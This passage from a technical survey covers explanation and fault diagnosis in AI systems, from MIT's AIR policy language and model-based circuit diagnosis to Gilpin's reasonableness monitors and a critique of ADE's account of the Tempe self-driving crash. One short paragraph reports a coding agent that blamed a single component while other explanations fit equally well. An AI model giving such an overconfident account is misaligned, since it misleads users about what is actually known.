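Sussman also co-wrote *Information Accountability* (2008) with Weitzner, Abelson and others. Systems usually protect personal information by controlling who can see it. That works poorly when people can copy information easily and programs can infer it from other databases, even if nobody has disclosed it. *Information Accountability* proposed relying more on rules about how people use information, and keeping enough of a record to enforce them. Following the article, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, defined information accountability to mean that it should be possible to determine how someone has used information and identify any inappropriate use.

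For example, an employer might learn from a job applicant's public posts that a relative is ill. The law may forbid the employer to consider this when deciding whom to hire, but access controls can't enforce that rule once the employer has read the posts. To find a violation, someone has to examine the decision and the information used to make it.

Checking afterwards can't always undo the harm. Punishing someone for leaking a medical record, for example, doesn't make the record private again. Checking afterwards works best where the prospect of getting caught deters misuse or where someone can reverse the decision. In *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life*, Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues, a group that includes some of the same researchers, later described it as a complement to preventive measures.

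According to MIT CSAIL, the MIT design had three parts: transaction logs, a language for writing policies, and tools for reasoning about whether the logged events complied with them. The language was AIR (Accountability in RDF). RDF is a standard format for stating facts on the web. An AIR rule has a pattern and an action to take when the data match it, or when they don't. According to MIT CSAIL, AIR links every action to the identifier of the rule and the pattern that matched.

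*AIR Policy Language* (Kagal, 2008) gives the example of a logged event in which someone refused a customer a service. AIR found the refusal incompatible with Massachusetts law on disability discrimination and gave as its reason that the refusal was based on health information. The company could contest this finding by arguing that the log was wrong about the refusal or that the rule misstated the law. AIR also produces its explanations as web data, so other programs can reason about them (MIT CSAIL, *AIR Web Rule Language*).

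A full record of the reasoning is often too long for the person who needs it. MIT CSAIL acknowledged that proof trees, which lay out every step of a deduction, contain too much information and are hard for ordinary users to understand. MIT CSAIL's *AIR Policy Language* (2008) explains that AIR therefore lets rule writers provide a custom justification, which changes the stored dependencies. This can make an explanation much easier to read, but it also lets them leave out a condition that affected the decision, so an auditor would want to see the automatically generated version too. The same concern applies to Gilpin's later monitors for neural components, which use AIR rules.

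### Explaining a skid from a car's messages

In a doctoral thesis supervised by Kagal and Sussman, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, Gilpin (2020) used stored dependencies to explain a car's behaviour after the event. A modern car has many small computers that control parts such as the brakes and send each other messages over an internal network. A log of those messages contains times, codes and numbers, but no explanation of what the car was doing.

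Gilpin and collaborators built a simulated car in a game engine and had it produce a log like this, with a set of readings every 0.005 seconds. They drove it through a model of a highway interchange and simulated a skid four times. Each time, the driver braked while turning at high speed, and only the rear wheels lost their grip.

The explanation program first smooths the readings and finds the periods when the car was braking, accelerating or turning. It then combines these periods by their timing, for example to find braking during a turn. This reduces thousands of readings to a few "intervals of interest". The summary of one skid lists the driver's braking separately from the driver-assistance system's braking, which began 0.06 seconds later. An insurer would want to know this distinction because a person and a machine were both controlling the car.

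Next, the program converts the numbers from an interval into simple descriptions such as "increasing" or "decreasing" and feeds them into two models. One describes how the brakes, steering and engine affect each other, and the other describes the forces on the wheels. Each model consists of small units that infer what they can from their neighbours' results and share their own. For instance, a tyre with low pressure has a smaller radius and so turns faster. A unit for the tyre can infer low pressure from fast rotation, or fast rotation from low pressure. The models record what each result depended on.

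A user can then ask about a result, such as the hydraulic pressure in the brakes during one braking interval. The program reports that the pressure was increasing, lists the inputs that led to this conclusion, and traces it to a change in braking recorded in the log. Another command follows the dependencies all the way back.

For the skid, the program explains that the rear wheels lost traction, so the friction on the tyres must have decreased, and so must the forces pressing the tyres and the road together. It also reports that this is consistent with the accelerometer readings. For an ordinary left turn, it finds that the force on the right wheels increased but stayed within the limit for traction, and concludes that the car is turning safely.

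These are demonstrations, and Gilpin does not report how often such explanations were correct. The two models run separately, so the program can't work out, for example, whether a car slowed down because of its brakes, a hill or both. The simulated data can't represent every way a real car might fail. The program explains a drive only after it has ended, and would have to run faster to be useful in a moving car.

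The skid explanation can also be wrong. The program concludes that the forces on the tyres "must have" decreased only because its model treats such a decrease as the cause of lost traction. On ice, a car can lose traction while those forces stay the same. The stored dependencies would then accurately show how the program reached a wrong conclusion.

### What makes these traces faithful

A rule trace is faithful by construction because the program records each step as it takes it. When MYCIN applied Rule 037, it recorded in its history tree the same rule and facts that produced the conclusion. An outsider with the rules and the facts can repeat the deduction, or remove a fact and see whether the program still reaches the conclusion.

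This holds only if the program records every step that affects its conclusions and builds its explanations from that record. Handwritten text can make an explanation differ from what the program did, and so can AIR's custom justifications. The record also needs the same protection from later changes as any other log.

Even then, the trace accurately records only the reasoning of the program that produced it. MYCIN's trace contained the reasons for the advice it gave. Gilpin's program explains the behavior of a car, but its trace contains only the reasons for its own diagnosis. If a neural network had decided to apply the brakes, the program might correctly explain how braking led to the skid without explaining why the network braked.

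Developers could try to get a similar trace from the network by saving its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. This record could be complete, and anyone with a copy of the network could reproduce it. But a single activation has no agreed meaning, unlike MYCIN's term "gram-negative", which doctors already understand. Researchers have to investigate what each activation represents. In many networks, each activation also depends on most or all of those in the layer before it, so a list of everything that supported an answer would include nearly the whole calculation, with nothing to separate the reasons from the rest.

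Researchers can still change an activation, run the network again and see what happens to the output. This tests cause and effect, much like withdrawing a belief from a truth maintenance system. But belief D already stands for a reviewer's approval, so withdrawing it tests the effect of that approval, whereas researchers need separate evidence to say which reason, if any, an activation stands for. A language model's written reasoning has a plain meaning, but the answer may not depend on it.

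## Predicting what should happen and explaining the difference

MYCIN's rules came from doctors' experience, so it could only recognise problems that an expert had already written rules for. Model-based diagnosis starts instead from how a device is meant to work. A program calculates what the device should do, compares this with what it did, and looks for parts whose failure would explain the difference. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) defined this method using logic. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) described a working program, the general diagnostic engine (GDE), which also recommends what to measure next.

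### A circuit with one wrong output

Both papers use a small circuit in which three multipliers feed two adders. Its five inputs are A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3.

| Component | What it computes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier M1 | X = A × C | 6 |
| Multiplier M2 | Y = B × D | 6 |
| Multiplier M3 | Z = C × E | 6 |
| Adder A1 | F = X + Y | 12 |
| Adder A2 | G = Y + Z | 12 |

F and G are the outputs, and X, Y and Z are internal values that nobody has measured yet. Both outputs should be 12, but an engineer measures F as 10 and G as 12.

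Most people would reasonably suspect M1 or A1, because those two affect only the wrong output, while M2 also affects the correct one. Reiter's definitions show what this guess leaves out.

Reiter starts with three things. The system description is a set of logical sentences about how the parts connect and how each one behaves when it is working. For example, if something is a multiplier and is not abnormal, its output is the product of its inputs. The components are a fixed list of the parts that might fail. The observations are the measured values, here the five inputs and two outputs. The theory also applies to systems other than circuits. In Reiter's medical example, an adult's heart normally beats between 70 and 90 times a minute.

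If the engineer assumes that all five components work, the description implies that F is 12, which contradicts the reading of 10. At least one of those assumptions must therefore be false. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the description and the observations. A diagnosis is a smallest set of components that the engineer can stop assuming to be sound so that the contradiction disappears. In Reiter's notation, a set Δ is a diagnosis if it is a minimal set for which

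SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) : c is a component outside Δ}

is consistent. SD is the system description, OBS is the observations, and ¬AB(c) means that component c is not abnormal. "Minimal" means that no smaller set contained in Δ would also do.

### From conflicts to diagnoses

If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, F would be 12. F is 10, so {M1, M2, A1} is the first conflict set.

The second conflict set comes from G, even though G has the expected value. Suppose M1 works, so X is 6. If A1 also works, Y must be 4, because F is 10. If M3 works, Z is 6, and if A2 works, G must be 4 + 6 = 10. But G is 12, so at least one of these four components is faulty, and {M1, M3, A1, A2} is a conflict set. M2 isn't in it because we didn't assume that M2 works.

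Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one member of every conflict set. M1 and A1 are each in both conflict sets, so a fault in either one alone would explain the readings. M2 is only in the first. If M2 alone were faulty and produced 4 instead of 6, F would be 10, but so would G. A diagnosis that includes M2 must therefore also include M3 or A2 from the second conflict set, whose error would bring G back to 12. M3 and A2 together would not explain the readings, because neither affects F.

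That leaves four diagnoses: {M1}, {A1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. Each diagnosis implies values for the three internal points, because the components not in it are assumed to work.

| Diagnosis | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| {M1} | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| {A1} | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {M2, M3} | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| {M2, A2} | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Each of the five components is either working or faulty, which gives 32 combinations, and the two output readings rule out only five of them. The four diagnoses represent the other 27, because adding a faulty component to a diagnosis never makes it inconsistent with the readings. In this theory, a faulty component can do anything, including produce the right answer for the current inputs.

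### Choosing what to measure

GDE ranks these possibilities using each component's probability of failing, which might come from the manufacturer or from past failures. De Kleer and Williams set it at 0.01 for every component and assume that components fail independently. Before any readings, the probability that only M1 is faulty is 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.0096. The probability that only M2 and M3 are faulty is 0.01² × 0.99³, or about 0.0001, 99 times smaller. After the two output readings, GDE removes the combinations they rule out and rescales the rest to total 1. M1 alone and A1 alone then have a probability of 0.478 each, and the other combinations share the remaining 0.044.

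To choose between measurements, GDE uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain it still is about the answer:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of each combination of faults. Entropy is highest when all the combinations are equally likely and close to zero when one is almost certain. GDE calculates the expected entropy after each possible measurement and recommends the measurement that leaves the least. It reports the result as a score, where 1 means the measurement would provide no information and 0 is ideal. Measuring X scores 0.28, compared with 0.94 for Y and 0.97 for Z, because the two leading diagnoses predict different values for X but the same values for Y and Z.

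GDE uses a form of truth maintenance, the technique Doyle described, to store every predicted value with the components it depends on. This lets GDE list in advance what each result would mean. If X is 4, M1 must be faulty, and that fault alone is enough to explain everything. If X is 6, the other three diagnoses remain. Any other value would mean that M1 and at least one other component are faulty.

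In de Kleer and Williams's example, X turns out to be 6. The probability that A1 alone is faulty rises to 0.942, and the next most likely explanations are six pairs of components, each with a probability just under 0.01.

But A1 is working. De Kleer and Williams had chosen an unusual case in which M2's output is too low by 2 and A2's is too high by 2, so the errors cancel at G. The next measurement gives Y as 4, which rules out A1 as the only fault and shows that M2 must be faulty. The last gives Z as 6, which raises the probability that M2 and A2 are the faulty pair to 0.970.

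The calculation that gave 0.942 was correct. If components fail independently one time in a hundred, a single faulty adder will usually be the right explanation for such readings. But de Kleer and Williams suggest that an engineer can stop measuring once one explanation reaches a threshold such as 0.9, or a higher one if a mistake would be expensive. An engineer who used 0.9 here would have stopped after measuring X and replaced a working adder. F would still have been 10 after the replacement, which would have revealed the mistake.

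The same method also works on a chain of components. De Kleer and Williams take four inverters in a row, each of which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. If the final output is wrong and each inverter has a 0.01 probability of failing, the best place to measure is the middle of the chain, which has a score of 0.31 (lower is better). If the first inverter's failure probability is 0.025 instead, measuring just after it is slightly better.

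### When a reading rules out every diagnosis

A measurement can also contradict all the existing diagnoses. In Reiter's example, two of the four diagnoses predict that Y is 6 and two predict that it is 4. If Y turns out to be 5, all four are wrong, and four new ones replace them: {M1, M2, M3}, {M1, M2, A2}, {M2, M3, A1} and {M2, A1, A2}. M2 must be faulty if Y is 5, but that still leaves each output off by 1, so each needs another faulty component to explain it.

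Reiter proved that this pattern is general. If every diagnosis predicts either that a reading will occur or that it won't, any new diagnosis that appears after the reading adds more faulty components to one that the reading ruled out. So an investigator can refute each diagnosis in turn and never run out of diagnoses, provided that the description and the readings don't contradict each other by themselves. In the extreme case, the explanation is that all five components are faulty. This predicts nothing about X, Y or Z, so no reading of them could refute it.

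For this reason Reiter adopts a principle of parsimony and counts only minimal sets as diagnoses. This is a sensible way to decide what to consider first, but a smaller explanation can still be false. If every measurement requires assuming another broken component, the investigator should also start to doubt the description of the system.

### When the expectation is wrong

De Kleer and Williams point out that a difference between a model and an object can be read in two ways. Someone repairing a device assumes the model is correct, so any difference means that a part has failed. A scientist developing a theory instead assumes nature is correct, so any difference means that the theory needs to change.

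Suppose an engineer deliberately altered A1 so that it subtracts 2 from its total, but nobody updated the design documents. F would then be 10 and G would be 12, as in the example, and X, Y and Z would all be 6. The diagnosis would point to A1 because it differs from the documents, but the mistake is in the documents. A technician who installed a standard adder would make the readings match the documents and might break the product. Measurements inside the circuit can't show whether A1 or the documents should be corrected, because that depends on what A1 was supposed to do.

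When a story contradicts what a story-reading program expected, the program usually has to assume that its expectation was wrong. Roger Schank, who studied how people and programs understand stories, argued that we understand events by expecting things to happen, and look for an explanation when an expectation fails. We often adapt an old explanation to the new case. Ram (1993) developed *AQUA*, a related story-reading program that uses questions to guide its search for explanations.

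*Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) extends this with Meta-AQUA, a program that also explains failures in its own reasoning. In one story, Elvis is bored and asks Lynn to play ball. Lynn hits the ball hard so that it will reach him. If the program's only explanation for why people hit things is that they want to hurt them, it would predict that Lynn hit the ball to hurt it, and the story would contradict this.

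The contradiction shows that something went wrong in the program's reasoning but not what. Cox and Ram group possible causes by whether they involve the program's knowledge, goals, reasoning methods, or input. In each group, the necessary item may be missing or wrong, or the program may have it but fail to select it when needed.

Meta-AQUA finds the cause by looking at a trace of its reasoning, which records how it reached its prediction and why it made each decision. It then retrieves a general pattern of failure from a library and fits the pattern to the trace. In the ball story, the program should find that it had no alternative explanation for hitting. Each pattern comes with learning goals, such as acquiring the missing explanation or learning to distinguish hitting something to hurt it from hitting something to move it.

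Forgetting is harder to diagnose because it leaves no event in the trace. Cox and Ram adapt a notation of Doyle's so that the program can represent two sets of beliefs, one for everything in its long-term memory and one for what it is currently using. An item in the first set but not the second is something the program knows but has failed to retrieve. From outside, this looks the same as not knowing the item, but the program has to fix it by reorganising its memory rather than by learning something new.

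Cox and Ram also distinguish failures in which the program had no expectation. It may have tried to explain an event and failed (an "impasse"), or not tried when it should have (a "surprise"). A check that only compares predictions with results would miss both.

In Cox and Ram's experiments, Meta-AQUA did significantly better when it set explicit learning goals after a failure than when it went straight to a learning method. Applying the methods in an arbitrary order could even leave it worse off than not learning at all. Cox and Ram explain that this could happen if a method that deletes low-confidence memories runs before one that strengthens memories, because the first can remove items that the second would have strengthened.

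This is evidence that diagnosing a reasoning failure can help a program learn, at least when its designers have already listed the kinds of mistake it can make. The experiments used stories from a generator in the same system. The ball story also provides the correct explanation after the program gets it wrong, which is more help than most investigators can expect.

### Changing the goal after a surprise

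An agent in a changing environment often has to respond before anyone tells it what went wrong. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced a framework for agents that choose their own goals when something unexpected happens. Its agent, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), is a planning system, not a language model. It breaks large tasks into smaller ones and has separate components for monitoring, explanation and managing goals.

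Suppose such an agent controls a simulated ship that is delivering supplies to a port. One pass through the cycle might look like this:

1. **Expectation:** the agent's plan implies that after an hour the ship will be halfway to the port, in clear water.
2. **Discrepancy:** the ship's sensors detect mines ahead.
3. **Explanation:** the agent looks for something it hasn't observed that would account for the mines, such as an enemy submarine that laid them.
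4. **New goal:** the agent adds the goal of finding the submarine and decides whether to do this before delivering the supplies.

A simpler agent would plan a route around the mines and continue to the port, but the submarine could go on laying mines. The explanation is useful because it changes what the agent should try to achieve, as well as how.

Molineaux and colleagues tested ARTUE in the TAO Sandbox, a simulation for Navy training. They found that it could perform well and that each component contributed to its performance. Klenk, Molineaux and Aha (2012), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations*, then compared it with an agent that kept to its initial plan and another that made a new plan whenever it detected a discrepancy but didn't change its goal. ARTUE outperformed both. Paisner, Cox and colleagues built another agent of this kind within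 a system called MIDCA and found that it did better than a less flexible approach under certain conditions.

These results are evidence that changing goals helps agents act well, but they are weaker evidence about whether the agents' explanations were true. If the mines in the example had drifted in from somewhere else, a ship that went looking for a submarine might still avoid them and score well. To assess the explanations, researchers would need to compare them with what happened in the simulation, which they can do because the simulator tracks everything, including what the agent can't observe.

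An explanation can also involve more than one hidden event. Task, Molineaux and colleagues treat explanation as maintaining a complete, plausible history of events that is consistent with the observations. The agent has to revise this history as new observations arrive. Several histories may fit the same observations. The mines might be new or might have been there for years, and the agent's next goal depends on which history it accepts.

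### What each method can and cannot explain

The three approaches depend on different knowledge, and each takes something for granted that may turn out to be the cause of the failure.

| Method | Needs in advance | Where it looks for the cause | Usually assumes is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based diagnosis | The design and a list of components | The listed components | The design and the readings |
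| Meta-AQUA | A trace of its reasoning and a library of failure patterns | Its knowledge, memory, goals, methods or input | The explanation that the story gives |
| Goal-driven autonomy | A model of its actions and of possible events | Facts and events it hasn't observed | Its model of how the world works |

All of these methods have trouble with causes that aren't on their list. Reiter gives the example of a bridge fault, an unintended connection between two wires in a circuit. His theory can't diagnose it because the connection isn't one of the components that might fail. Similarly, an agent whose model doesn't include submarines can't conclude that one laid the mines. Researchers later extended ARTUE to learn about unknown kinds of events from the surprises they caused.

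Model-based diagnosis does not require a list of the ways each component can fail. This is a great advantage with new equipment, because nobody has yet seen how it breaks. However, the method also accepts faults that no real component would have. In the circuit, {M2, M3} is a valid diagnosis only if M2 produces 4 and M3 produces exactly 8. An engineer who knew how multipliers fail might rule this out at once, but GDE has no information about how they fail.

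SOPHIE, an earlier system for circuits, did store the possible failures of each component. It could therefore clear a component by showing that none of its known failures would account for the readings. If the stored list was incomplete, though, this could clear the faulty one. GDE's mistakes tend to go the other way. When it fails to work out one of the consequences of the readings, it finds fewer conflicts and keeps more suspects, but doesn't eliminate a suspect by mistake. For an investigation, a list that is too long is usually better than one that leaves out the culprit. (Reiter's original procedure could leave out valid diagnoses in some cases, and other researchers later corrected it.)

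The probabilities also assume that components fail independently. If M2 and A2 share a chip that has overheated, a double fault may be far more likely than one in ten thousand. De Kleer and Williams note that their approach could be extended to such cases, but that this would require a lot of data. They also exclude components that fail intermittently, because GDE treats a measured value as permanent. This would seriously limit its use with language-model agents, whose behaviour varies between runs.

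### Explanations that fit equally well

After measuring only F and G, the engineer has no reason to suspect M1 more than A1. A fault in either one alone would fit all the readings, and the two faults are equally probable. An account that named A1 but not M1 would be consistent with everything known about the circuit, but it would overstate how much the engineer knew.

The coding agent that blamed one audio component for the silence gave a similar false impression, since faults in several other parts would have explained it just as well. The user needed to know which other explanations the agent had considered and what, if anything, had ruled them out.

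Some rival explanations remain even after every available measurement. In the circuit, M2 and A2 are certainly faulty once the engineer has measured X, Y and Z, but M1, M3 and A1 each still have a probability of about 0.01 of being faulty in ways that the current inputs don't reveal. For example, an inverter that always produces 1 seems to work while its input is 0. The engineer would have to change the inputs to find such faults, and other diagnostic programs of the period generated test inputs for this purpose.

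Rival explanations of a story or a failed plan are harder to rank, since there are seldom failure rates to start from. The ship's designers could assign probabilities to new and old minefields, but those numbers might be guesses. It is then more useful to look for an observation that the explanations predict differently, as GDE does when it recommends measuring X.

An outsider can check a diagnosis the same way. {M1} predicts that X is 4, so an engineer who finds 6 has refuted it, without having to trust the program or know how it reached the diagnosis. Finding that Z is 6 would be a much weaker test, because three of the four diagnoses predict that value. An explanation that involves a recent submarine predicts that an earlier survey of the same water found no mines. Meta-AQUA can even refute its diagnoses of itself this way. If it concludes that it lacks a piece of knowledge and then finds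 that knowledge in its memory, the diagnosis was wrong, and the program can abandon the goal of acquiring that knowledge.

As with Zhao's auditable claims, someone has to settle the prediction before taking the measurement, or they could add another faulty component to the explanation afterwards. The test also depends on having a usable description of normal behaviour. An engineer can write one for an adder, but not for the numbers inside a neural network. They can, however, describe at least part of the world that the network's outputs refer to, using common-sense facts like "mailboxes don't cross streets".

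## Checking neural components against common-sense rules

A car's vision system may be a neural network that nobody can read, but its output can be a plain statement such as "a mailbox crosses the street". People can tell that this is wrong without looking inside the network. Gilpin built programs, called reasonableness monitors, that make the same kind of check. A monitor surrounds one component of a machine, tests the component's output against common-sense facts and rules, and returns a verdict of "reasonable" or "unreasonable" with its reasons. The rules are the expectation, and an output that breaks them is the discrepancy.

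A monitor doesn't need access to the network's code or training data, so it can also check a component that its maker keeps secret. Gilpin wanted monitors to work while the machine is running, when it may still be possible to act on a bad output.

### From a sentence to a verdict

The first version worked on short descriptions of scenes, like those that image-captioning programs produce. It used a vocabulary from Roger Schank, who proposed that a small number of basic acts underlie the many verbs of a language. Gilpin took the physical acts, chose a few anchor words for each, and listed the kinds of things that can perform it.

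| Act | Anchor words | Permitted actors include |
|---|---|---|
| INGEST | eat, drink, ingest | person, animal, vehicle |
| EXPEL | expel | person, animal, vehicle |
| GRASP | grasp, grab | person, animal, vehicle, object |
| MOVE | move, action, go | person, animal, vehicle |
| PROPEL | propel, hit | person, animal, vehicle, weather |

The monitor connects other words to this list through ConceptNet, a free database of everyday facts that takes the form of links between words, such as "a dog is an animal". Given "a mailbox crosses the street", it goes through these steps:

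1. It labels each word's part of speech and picks out the actor ("a mailbox"), the verb ("crosses") and the object ("the street").
2. It looks up "cross" in ConceptNet and follows the "is a" links to the nearest anchor word, which belongs to MOVE.
3. It looks up "mailbox" in the same way and finds that a mailbox is an object, and not a person, animal or vehicle.
4. MOVE requires an actor that can move by itself. A mailbox can't, so the monitor returns "unreasonable" and gives this conflict as the reason.

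The monitor also checks the object of the action. "A man pushes the wind" has a suitable actor for PROPEL, but the monitor rejects it because wind isn't a physical thing that someone can push.

Context can reverse the monitor's verdict. If the sentence is "a mailbox crosses the street in a hurricane", the monitor picks up the last phrase and changes the act from MOVE to PROPEL. Weather can propel objects like mailboxes, so the monitor judges the sentence reasonable. This works because Gilpin entered hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods by hand as conditions that can move objects. A mailbox can also cross a street on the back of a truck, but the monitor would presumably reject a sentence saying so until someone added another special case.

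Hand-written rules can also be wrong. In the table above, an ordinary object can perform GRASP, so a program that followed the table would accept "a mailbox grabs a person". Elsewhere, the thesis requires the actor to be animate, which would rule this out. A reader can at least find such a mistake because the rules are written out.

Gilpin then made a more general version whose rules are written in AIR, the language from MIT's work on information accountability. For monitoring a car's planning system, a script searched the Massachusetts driving handbook for sentences containing words such as "if" and "because", and turned them into 221 rules. Gilpin checked these and kept 90. With those, the monitor can reject a plan to move forward and give a pedestrian in the road as the reason.

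### Accurate verdicts and convincing explanations

Gilpin tested the planning monitor on every combination of four traffic-light states (red, yellow, green or no light), three actions (go forward, turn or stop), and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. The monitor judged all 24 cases correctly. This confirms that the rules work as intended in these cases, but it is weak evidence about real streets, where many more situations arise. Gilpin expected that a working vehicle might need more complex rules.

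The scene monitor had a harder test, a set of 100 descriptions that Gilpin wrote, half of them reasonable. It misjudged 18, rejecting ten reasonable descriptions and accepting eight unreasonable ones. The parser caused four of these mistakes and ConceptNet caused the other fourteen. For example, the monitor accepted "a hamburger crossing the street" on the grounds that a hamburger is an animal, because ConceptNet linked hamburger to food and food to animal. The reasoning was valid but one of the facts was false, and the monitor's stated reason made that fact easy to find.

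Gilpin also recruited 100 people online to rate 40 explanations from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing"). Half the explanations supported a "reasonable" verdict and half an "unreasonable" one. The average rating was 3.94. This measures how plausible the explanations are, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, not how often the verdicts are right. The raters did not have to pick out wrong verdicts, so the study can't show whether the explanations would help people catch them. A better test would include some wrong verdicts and measure whether people trusted those less.

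Gilpin had not tried the monitor on captions from a real captioning program, and points out that those captions usually go wrong in a different way, by describing a sensible scene that isn't the one in the picture. If a child is crossing the road and the caption is "a dog crosses the street", the monitor will accept it, because dogs do cross streets. The monitor checks only the words, so it can reject a statement that conflicts with common sense but can't tell whether a sensible statement is true. It may also reject a true statement about something strange, and strange events are often the ones a driver most needs to notice.

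### Settling disagreements between components

Another component can supply some of the missing evidence. A self-driving car may observe the same object with cameras and lidar, a sensor that fires laser pulses and measures how long they take to bounce back. If the two disagree, something is wrong even if each output is reasonable by itself.

Gilpin's full architecture, Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE), puts a monitor around each subsystem and a program called an explanation synthesizer above the monitors. ADE first translates each subsystem's output into simple descriptions, since a camera system produces labels while a lidar produces thousands of distances. The monitors then check these descriptions. Finally, the synthesizer summarises the results or, if they conflict, weighs the monitors' reasons to work out which subsystem to trust and explains why.

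To do this, the synthesizer needs to know what matters most. Gilpin set four priorities, in this order: the passengers' safety, their feeling of safety, their comfort, and efficiency. Only passenger safety was part of the working program. It has a definition in logic, which in simplified form is:

safe(v, s, t) if moving(car, v, s) and moving(car, v, t) and no object is a threat at s or t

threat(x, s) if and only if moving(x, s) and near(x, car, s) and large(x, s)

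Here s and t are two successive moments, v is a rough description of the car's speed and direction, and x is any object the car has detected. In words, the passengers are safe if the car continues steadily and nothing large is moving nearby.

The synthesizer starts from the goal "the passenger is safe" and works backwards, much as MYCIN did, to find everything that must hold for the goal to succeed. The result is a goal tree:

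- The car moves in the same way at both moments.
- For every object, at the earlier moment, at least one of these is true: it isn't moving, it isn't near, or it isn't large.
- The same holds for every object at the later moment.

People can also use the tree to find out what would have changed the verdict. Suppose a large object is moving near the car and everything else is in order, so the goal fails. If the object had been small, or stationary, or far away at both moments, every branch would succeed and so would the goal. Gilpin hoped that people could use such answers to challenge a machine's account in an adversarial proceeding, such as a court case. As with a truth maintenance system, the answers cover only the program's own conclusions.

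Because the definition is explicit, a critic can find its gaps. A person standing still in the road is not a threat under this rule, because a threat has to be moving. The top priority also protects only the people in the car, so a pedestrian counts only as a possible danger to them. *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, a shorter paper by Gilpin on the same design, also mentions pedestrian safety, but its rules define safety only for the passenger.

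### The Tempe crash in simulation

ADE's main demonstration uses a real accident. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

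Gilpin worked from a preliminary official report, according to which the software had classified the woman as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, and then as a bicycle. Gilpin and colleagues recreated the accident in Carla, an open-source driving simulator, and ran ADE on the resulting log. The monitors produced these verdicts:

| Subsystem | Description it gave | Monitor's verdict | Recommendation |
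|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Labels switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Unreasonable: the labels have nothing in common except their location | Discount |
| Lidar | A large moving object | Reasonable | Avoid the object |
| Control (brakes, steering and power) | Moving fast and straight for the last ten seconds | Reasonable | Proceed |

The lidar detected a large, moving object nearby, which met the definition of a threat, so the passenger-safety goal failed. The synthesizer therefore relied on the lidar and discounted the vision labels, though it still counted the vision system's detection of something at that spot. Its final explanation included a recommendation to "veer and slow down", because the car was travelling too fast to stop suddenly. It also described the vision system as inconsistent and the lidar data as a strong reason to avoid the object.

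Gilpin supplied the changing vision labels by hand to match the preliminary report, rather than running a neural network on the simulated scene. Carla couldn't simulate a person walking with a bicycle, so Gilpin added noise to the lidar data to make the detected object about as long as a bicycle. Gilpin says that a simulation was necessary because the accident data had not been released, and that the safety rules were also hand-coded.

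The demonstration therefore shows how ADE reasons about a disagreement once it has one. It is not evidence that ADE would have found the disagreement in the real car, because the vision verdict follows almost directly from the labels Gilpin supplied.

### What the crash investigators found

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, did have the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds:

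| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, by radar | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, by lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, by lidar | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object, by lidar | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, by lidar | Stationary, then along the next lane |
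| 1.5 | Unknown object, by lidar | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, by lidar | In the car's path |

ADE's explanation attributed the inconsistency to the vision system and recommended trusting the lidar, but in the real car the lidar produced all of these changing labels except the first. The NTSB published its final report in November 2019, but Gilpin's 2020 thesis still relied on the preliminary one.

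The labels mattered because, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted an object's path from its type and its previous positions. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane, but treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software also stopped using the object's previous positions, which would have shown that something was steadily crossing the road. It therefore treated the woman as a series of new objects, each either standing still or travelling along the next lane. The software also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

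ADE could have had the same problem. Its definition of a threat requires the object to be moving, and the car's software failed to predict the object's movement after each new label. ADE would have needed to ignore the labels and work out the movement from the lidar's raw distances. Gilpin's design includes a program that turns raw lidar data into descriptions of size and movement, but nobody tested it on the data from the crash.

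A further cause was the software's rules for braking, not its perception. The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but it then held off braking for one second. The NTSB found that Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

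Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. Volvo later simulated the incident with that braking switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three. ADE's account mentions neither the one-second delay nor the disabled emergency braking. Its control monitor classified the car's behaviour as reasonable because the car had been driving fast and straight, and its rules did not test how the braking software would respond in an emergency.

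ADE's statement that the car was too fast to stop suddenly is also misleading. According to the NTSB, the car was travelling at 44 mph and was about 350 feet from the woman when it first detected her. To stop within that distance, it would have needed a steady deceleration of about 1.8 metres per second squared, roughly a quarter of the 7 metres per second squared that the software allowed. ADE's statement seems to come from a general driving rule against sudden stops at high speed. The printed reasoning contains no calculation of the stopping distance.

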